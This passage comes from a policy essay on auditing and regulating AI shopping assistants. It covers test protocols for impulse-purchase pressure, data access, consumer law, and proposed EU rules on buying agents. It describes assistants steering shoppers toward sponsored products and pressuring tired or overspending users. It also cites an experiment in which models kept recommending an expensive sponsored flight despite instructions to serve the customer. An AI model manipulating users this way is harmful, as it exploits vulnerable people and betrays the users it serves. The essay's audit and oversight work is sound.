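An outside group with a modest budget can test for blatant steering in an afternoon. Inducement and returns are far harder to test, because most visitors don't buy anything and most buyers keep what they bought. If 2.2% of visitors place an order, a shop needs nearly 1.2 million visitors per group to collect 25,500 orders in each. The formula also assumes that the sessions are independent. If an auditor runs 1,160 sessions from ten accounts and the assistant remembers earlier conversations, the test provides much less information than 1,160 independent sessions would.

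### A protocol for impulse purchases

The tests above could reveal steering or extra sales, but none checks whether an assistant presses people harder when they are more likely to give in. An auditor could test this in two stages, first with scripted customers and then with real ones.

In the first stage, the auditor opens many test accounts and varies three things about the supposed customer.

| What varies | One version | The other version |
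|---|---|---|
| Time of day | 11 a.m. | 11:30 p.m. |
| Stated mood | No mention | "I've had a miserable day" |
| Spending history | Ordinary past conversations | Past messages about overspending and wanting to stop |

These make eight combinations. In half of the sessions, the customer asks how to wash a coat they already own, so any product the assistant offers is an interruption. In the rest, the customer asks about jackets under $100 and then writes, "I'll leave it for now." The auditor should base the wording on real conversations. According to *Iterating Toward Better Search* (2026), when one model writes both sides of a shopping conversation, the simulated customer makes more formal requests than real customers do and adds items to the basket less often.

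The auditor then counts four things in each session:

- statements that hurry the customer, and whether they are true
- products that the assistant raises without being asked
- further offers after the customer has declined
- the total price of everything the assistant suggests or puts in the basket

People who do not know which version they are reading should check a sample of the counts. The auditor should run all eight combinations in the same weeks, because companies change their models without notice.

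This design uses sessions efficiently because the same ones serve all three comparisons. Suppose the auditor runs 580 sessions for each combination, or 4,640 in all, and half are about washing a coat. The auditor can then compare morning with night, neutral mood with low mood, and ordinary history with overspending, each time with 1,160 coat-washing sessions on each side. That is enough to detect a rise in interruptions from 22% to 27%. Finding out whether the late hour matters more for overspenders than for other people would take roughly four times as many sessions.

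An assistant could reasonably use a customer's mood or spending history to help them, for example by offering fewer products to someone who wants to spend less, or by suggesting they wait until morning. It would be worrying if customers who admitted to overspending got more offers, more pressure to buy quickly or more expensive baskets.

Scripted customers do not spend their own money or regret purchases, so the second stage needs real customers and a company's cooperation. Because the company cannot control customers' moods, it would vary the assistant instead. It would randomly assign customers to one of three groups: no assistant, the usual assistant, or an assistant whose product suggestions cannot draw on the time, the customer's mood or their spending history. No customer would face more pressure to buy than they do now.

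The difference in total spending between the first two groups measures inducement at that shop. The difference in spending between the two assistant groups shows how much of the spending depends on knowing the customer's state. For every group, the company would record basket value, returns over at least 60 days, and complaints. It would also ask buyers the next day and again after a month whether, in hindsight, they would still have bought the product at that price.

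Some buyers will have talked themselves into liking what they bought, so the company could ask customers at the start, on an ordinary morning, what they plan to buy that month and what they would rather not spend money on. It should ask only a random half of them, because the question itself may make people more careful. If someone ruled out a purchase in advance, made it anyway and still regrets it a month later, that is about the clearest evidence of a harmful impulse that a survey can provide.

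The company should count regretted purchases per 1,000 customers assigned to each group. The percentage of purchases regretted could fall even as their number rose, if the assistant also induced many purchases people were happy with. If the usual assistant sold more late at night than the restricted one and customers regretted most of the extra purchases, the company would be profiting from impulse. If customers were as happy with the extra purchases as with the rest, the assistant would mostly be selling them things they were glad to have.

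### What only the companies can see

Outsiders can collect an assistant's answers, but they cannot see its system prompt, the information it has stored about a customer, or the products it rejected. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* describes what OpenAI has published about how it selects advertisements, but the published material does not include the bids and relevance scores behind any particular advertisement. The assistant's owner also has the results of its own experiments, which may already show whether late-night offers sell more.

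Researchers who work with a company may get only some of its data. The retailer that Fang and colleagues studied gave them data on orders, returns and ratings but withheld the conversations, citing confidentiality and customers' privacy.

The full record may also be split among several companies. When someone finds a coat in ChatGPT and pays on the retailer's website, OpenAI has the conversation and the retailer has the order and any return. Neither knows whether the customer would otherwise have bought a coat from another shop, though the customer's bank or card company may be able to tell. An auditor would have to link all three sets of records, with customers' consent or under a legal power to demand the data, and would still need to ask customers whether they were glad they bought the coat.

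## Rules for shopping agents

An audit can show that a shopping assistant pressures its users, but a regulator can act only if the pressure is illegal. Consumer law mostly holds a company responsible for its software's messages as if an employee had written them. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) confirmed this in March 2026. In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), it wrote that an agent that "steers, pressures or misleads consumers in ways that harm their economic interests" is likely to be breaking the law. The CMA also published guidance for businesses. According to a summary by the law firm Cripps, also titled *Agentic AI and consumers*, companies should train agents to respect consumers' rights, have people oversee them and fix problems quickly. The guidance is not binding, but the CMA will not accept an agent's autonomy or complexity as an excuse.

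In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) ban on unfair or deceptive practices has no exemption for AI. In a non-binding 2023 blog post about generative AI, FTC staff wrote that people should know when an answer steers them to a product because of a commercial relationship.

### Three cases under existing law

In the first case, a suitcase maker pays an assistant's owner, and the assistant recommends the suitcase without mentioning the payment. This is probably illegal in all three places. The FTC treats an advertisement as deceptive if reasonable people would not realise it is one. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans disguising paid promotion as editorial content and hiding paid placement in search results. Britain also bans disguised promotion.

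Once the assistant discloses the payment, though, it can usually keep persuading shoppers. It could mention real drawbacks of every suitcase except the sponsored one. A regulator might call that a misleading omission, but would have to show that the missing information mattered to buyers' decisions.

In the second case, a user says late at night that she is exhausted, and the assistant truthfully replies that the sale ends at midnight and she should buy now. American law probably allows this, because the assistant said nothing false and she could have closed the chat. The EU directive's rule on aggressive selling probably does not cover ordinary tiredness. But the directive blacklists persistent, unwanted sales messages, so an assistant that repeated the offer after she declined would be harder to defend. British law may go slightly further, since it covers vulnerability caused by a person's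 circumstances. The CMA would have to show that the message amounted to unfair pressure, though, which would be hard with a single truthful reminder.

In the third case, a buying agent orders the wrong kettle because a shop's page has a fake one-hour timer. The shop's false claim is illegal under the EU and British blacklists of unfair commercial practices, and the FTC can treat it as deceptive. The law is less clear if the shop shows the timer only to agents, because the law protects consumers and no consumer saw the timer. Courts should probably treat misleading a person's agent as misleading the person, because the person pays either way.

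European and British buyers can usually return the kettle within 14 days. Americans have to rely on the shop's return policy or prove deception. None of these laws clearly settles whether the agent's provider owes the buyer anything for failing to spot the trick. The buyer may also never learn about the timer, and so never complain.

### ChatGPT's new duties in Europe

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the Digital Services Act's strictest category for search services. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), which cites the Commission's announcement as IP/26/1772, puts ChatGPT's average monthly users in the EU at 159.1 million, about three and a half times the 45 million that trigger designation. OpenAI has four months to comply, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces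 extra obligations under DSA* (2026), so the extra duties start around the end of December.

OpenAI will have to assess the systemic risks of its service every year and before launching any feature likely to affect those risks critically, and then take reasonable steps to reduce them. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that these include risks to consumer protection in online purchasing. Before it could offer its wallet to free users in Europe, OpenAI might have to assess the effects of showing advertisements to people who can pay with a fingerprint.

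An independent firm must audit OpenAI's compliance every year at OpenAI's expense. Unlike the audits in the previous section, this one checks whether OpenAI has met its legal duties, so the firm could approve a careful risk assessment that never measured how many purchases people regretted. OpenAI must publish the assessment and the audit report, but only after the audit is finished, so the first ones may not appear until 2028.

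Researchers can apply to a national regulator for access to internal data if they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest and are studying systemic risks. They could ask, for example, how often ChatGPT suggests products to people who have mentioned debt. OpenAI can object on grounds such as trade secrets. The researchers cannot make the company run a randomised experiment, and the right does not cover ordinary retailers' order records.

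OpenAI must also keep a public archive of its advertisements, showing who paid for each and when it ran. The archive would make it much easier to test whether ChatGPT recommends a brand more often once the brand starts advertising.

The designation does not subject ChatGPT to the act's ban on manipulative design, which covers online platforms but not search engines. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions to be answered only as the Commission starts supervising the service. These presumably include how far the designation covers OpenAI's buying agents.

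### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The main ban has four conditions:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
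3. People therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation, and it also requires significant harm.

The third condition resembles inducement, though it would also cover steering. The fourth condition excludes most shopping, because financial loss can count as harm, but the loss from a $60 coat is unlikely to be significant for most buyers. The act also counts harm to groups, so an assistant that persuaded a million people to buy such coats might qualify, though it is unclear how far small losses add up.

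An assistant that recommends a payday lender to someone who cannot pay the rent comes much closer, because the harm may be serious and the person's economic situation makes them vulnerable. Under the act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law are not manipulative in themselves. The hidden sponsorship is the most plainly deceptive of the three cases above, but steering someone to a different suitcase rarely causes significant harm.

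### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and add rules for digital markets. Because the act is a regulation, it would apply directly in all 27 member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force. *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of expert comments from Germany's Science Media Center, cites a timetable under which the act would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

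The proposed Digital Fairness Act would extend the ban on manipulative design to every trader with an online interface, closing the gap left by the Digital Services Act (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases. The blacklist would include ten dark patterns, among them presenting a refusal as the wrong choice (Dolejš, *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). False claims that a product has almost sold out would also be illegal (Xinhua, *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers*, 2026), though true claims would probably remain legal.

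A free trial would become a paid subscription only if the customer expressly agreed when the trial ended. This would have protected people who joined Amazon Prime by accident. Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, welcomes the rule in *Digitalregeln* but warns that a company could avoid it by charging one euro for the trial.

Article 26 covers buying agents. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by the law firm William Fry, explains that users would have to choose one of three settings when they first use an agent. They could confirm every purchase, confirm only purchases that meet criteria such as a price limit, or let the agent buy without asking. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a purchase, or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation whatever the setting.

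The article covers software that can make contracts on its own, even if the user approves each contract. It does not seem to cover assistants that only recommend products and leave the user to pay, although such assistants produced the largest steering effects in the experiments. The general rules on manipulation and hidden advertising would still apply to them.

### Disclosure

Disclosure rules work if people discount advice once they know who paid for it. The bookshop results suggest that many do not, at least when they see only a label and a general warning. Telling people exactly what instructions a chatbot had was more effective in the political experiment, where it roughly halved the change in opinions. A rule could therefore require an assistant to disclose both that somebody paid and that its operator told it to favour a product.

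Labelling is a small burden, and the law already requires something like it. Publishing instructions would have greater drawbacks, because companies regard them as confidential and sellers could study them to game the recommendations. Companies could avoid much of this problem by publishing only a short statement of any instruction that favours a seller. Auditors could detect missing labels by comparing an assistant's answers with a public archive of advertisements, but only if the archive also covered commissions and other payments.

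There is little opposition to disclosure itself. Dolejš reports that Busch, whose research the Commission's impact assessment draws on, values the rule for agents because it should keep them from becoming "double agents". Digital-rights groups worry that such rules leave too much of the work to users. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), of the network European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal but makes this objection to it.

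### Separating recommendations from sales incentives

A stricter rule would prevent payment from influencing recommendations at all. OpenAI says it already works this way, and that its advertisements appear below answers and do not affect them. The evidence for separating payment from recommendations is fairly good, since the bookshop assistants steered readers strongly only when told to promote the sponsored books.

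The separation would have to cover the whole conversation, because an assistant can also use its questions to steer shoppers. Separation does little to stop an assistant from inducing purchases, since a commission still makes any sale more profitable than no sale.

A ban on commission would deal with that. Britain has barred financial advisers from taking commission on new investment products since the end of 2012, and a common complaint is that people with modest savings then found advice harder to afford. A ban for shopping agents could similarly make the free assistants that most people use scarcer or worse.

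The Commission chose a milder approach. Under Article 26, an agent funded by subscriptions could buy on its own, while one that earns commission would have to ask the user before each purchase. If users dislike the interruptions, providers will have a reason to give up the commission. The rule would be hard to enforce, because a payment hidden in a wider deal between a retailer and an AI company would be visible only in their contracts and accounts.

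### Limits on urgency and on using emotional state

False urgency is already illegal in Europe and Britain, so new rules would mainly affect true claims of urgency. Banning those entirely would be a mistake, because the woman who had wanted a coat for a week needed to know that only two were left. A narrower rule could let an assistant state a deadline once but not repeat it after the shopper declines, or let it mention deadlines only for products the shopper had asked about. Like England's rules on sweets at the till, this would restrict how products are sold without requiring anyone to judge the shopper's state of mind.

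Test customers following a script could detect breaches of these rules cheaply. The benefit of the rules is uncertain. In the supplement experiment, scarcity notices only slightly raised people's stated urge to buy, and no published experiment has measured how an assistant's true reminders affect spending.

Using a person's emotional state is the more serious concern. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025) reports that the Commission's 2025 consultation listed advertising that exploits personal problems, financial challenges or negative mental states. The Commission's impact assessment favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposal leaves it out, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. The proposal bans only profiling that uses sensitive categories of data, such as health, or that targets people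 the trader knows to be minors. Under these rules, it would probably be legal to target a user with an advertisement because she had a bad day at work, but not because she has depression.

Another article might cover the late-night discount. It bans personalised prices that are likely to cause harm when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is vulnerable. The clothes shop had the customer's written request for a spending limit, which could be evidence that it knew. But a court would have to accept overspending as a serious enough vulnerability, and the shop could avoid the ban by sending him the same message with the ordinary price.

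A broader rule could forbid companies from using a shopper's mood, money troubles or past overspending to sell, but let them use the same information to show fewer offers or suggest waiting. DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on platform law, supports a similar rule that would make exploiting consumers' digital vulnerability a breach of the care that professionals owe them. In practice, though, an assistant cannot easily ignore what its user has just written. A regulator could vary the stated mood in scripted conversations to see whether the offers change, then ask the company for records of how its system chooses them. The rule would put little burden on honest sellers and would target the conduct that existing law handles worst, although nobody has yet measured how common that conduct is.

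### Confirmation and delay

Requiring users to confirm each purchase stops an agent from buying something they never agreed to. Like any review screen, a confirmation screen is better at helping people catch unwanted extras than at helping them notice they were steered toward a product, and an excited person can confirm in a second. People who supervised OpenAI's Operator did worst on the decisions it referred to them, and users who are asked to confirm thirty times a month may start approving without reading.

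Regulators could check compliance from the agent's records or with test purchases. Busch has long supported built-in confirmation. *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* (Tamim, 2025) describes Busch's argument that consumer law must work when machines carry out the transaction. Sellers and agent providers lose the most, through abandoned orders, and users lose some of the time that delegation was meant to save.

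Waiting gives an urge time to fade, and the bank gambling blocks suggest that some people want a delay. None of the three settings in Article 26 includes one. The woman in the earlier example asked her agent to wait two days before loosening her rule. But users have the right to change their setting at any time, and if that means every change must take effect at once, her safeguard might be illegal. Lawmakers could avoid this by letting users choose a delay for changes that make spending easier.

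A compulsory delay for everyone would be much harder to justify. It would slow down purchases of necessities such as nappies as well as impulse purchases, and shoppers could miss products they had good reason to want. Requiring every agent to offer an optional delay would burden shoppers far less.

### A duty of loyalty

A duty of loyalty would require an agent's provider to put the user's interests ahead of its own and the seller's. It would cover conduct that more specific rules miss, such as choosing which questions to ask or warning only about rival products. The CMA warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant". William Fry regards Article 26's rule on conflicted purchases as a duty of loyalty written as a product requirement, but the rule applies only when there is a payment or another conflict.

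A company could not meet such a duty just by adding a sentence to the system prompt. In the flight experiment, some models recommended the expensive sponsored flight in most replies even when the researchers told them to serve only the customer. An auditor could run the same requests with and without sponsors, and treat recommendations that are worse for the user when sponsors are included as evidence of a breach.

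The duty of loyalty is vague about impulse purchases. Someone who orders a $420 jacket at 11:40 p.m. may have different interests by morning, and a provider could reasonably fear a lawsuit whether its agent bought the jacket or not. The duty would work best if loyalty meant following the user's instructions, including limits set in advance, and never profiting from getting the user to break them. BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, makes a related request in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which is that fairness by design and by default be part of every trader's professional duties. The duty of loyalty would be most expensive for companies that offer free agents and earn their money from sellers.

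### Who pays for an unwanted purchase

If an agent buys the wrong thing, an American user will often have to pay. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* compares using an agent to handing someone a credit card, since the bank treats the purchase as authorised even if that person buys the wrong item. According to the article, American Express is the only card provider that currently protects customers against an agent's mistakes. Much of the article relies on the head of an identity-verification company, which would benefit from demand for stricter checks.

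In September 2026, a coalition of global banks warned that shopping agents could outpace consumer protections and industry standards, expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). The banks are mainly worried about fraud rather than regretted purchases, and they have an interest in who bears the losses. ChatGPT Wallet's payment tokens protect card details, but they do not help when the agent buys the wrong product from the intended shop.

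If an agent's provider had to pay for the agent's mistakes, it would have much more reason to prevent them than it does under the present rules. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 purchases at $50 each and 20 are wrong. Refunding those 20 would cost the provider $1,000, or $1 for every purchase the agent makes. Halving the errors would save 50 cents per purchase, so the provider would gain from any improvement that did this for less.

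It is hard to tell an agent's error from a user's change of mind. If 20 more users claimed that the agent had misunderstood them when they only regretted buying, the cost would double and providers would raise their fees for everyone. A record of the user's instructions, the pages the agent saw and the purchase would settle many disputes, but it would also contain a lot of private information. The proposed act would give users a lasting copy of the setting they chose, which would help show whether an agent had exceeded its limits.

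The law firm Freshfields discusses the Commission's finding that sellers generally welcome business from automated buyers, but that purchases beyond what the user consented to may lead to disputes over whether the contract is valid. Some shops may therefore want to keep agents out. A fair rule would make the shop pay if it used a fake timer, the provider pay if its agent ignored a clear instruction, and the user pay if they asked for the purchase and later regretted it, subject to any right of return.

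### The case for relying on existing law and competition

DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association for technology companies, argues that a new act would duplicate laws that already cover manipulative design, false urgency and subscription traps. *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025) reports that Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission much the same, but disagrees with them. The companies have a strong case on hidden sponsorship and fake timers, because both are already illegal and the harder problem is finding them. General principles also stay useful longer than detailed rules, which matters because a law that starts to apply around 2030 will govern agents quite unlike today's.

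SVRV's *Perspectives for a Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a brief from the German government's consumer advisory council, replies that enforcement can only be as good as the rules. The second case supports this. Better enforcement would not help the exhausted user, because it is doubtful that anyone broke a law. A regulator that tried to extend the existing rules to such a case might be in court for years before learning whether they apply.

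BEUC puts the annual financial harm from unfair online practices in the EU at €7.9 billion or more. The Commission estimates that its proposals could prevent €13.7 billion of harm a year, which includes the value of lost time, as Domínguez de Olazábal notes. Both figures cover all kinds of online practices, so neither shows how much of the harm comes from shopping agents.

Competition could protect buyers too. Asking a second assistant takes a minute, and a company can advertise that its agent takes no money from sellers, as Anthropic has done by promising to keep paid promotion out of Claude. Shoppers can switch to another assistant if they notice that theirs recommends overpriced flights, but most readers in the bookshop experiment did not report any bias.

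Switching also becomes harder as an agent gathers data on its user's sizes, budget and habits. The CMA warns of this lock-in and wants people to be able to take their data elsewhere. Agents need access to shops, too. In August 2026 an American appeals court lifted an order that Amazon had won against a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity. On the evidence before it, the court held that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's site. Rulings like this make it easier for independent agents to compete with a retailer's own assistant.

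Competition is less likely to reduce inducement than it is to reduce steering. A person can compare two prices for the same flight, but can't easily tell whether they would have bought something without the assistant's influence. Some shoppers may prefer the assistant that makes buying most enjoyable, particularly late at night.
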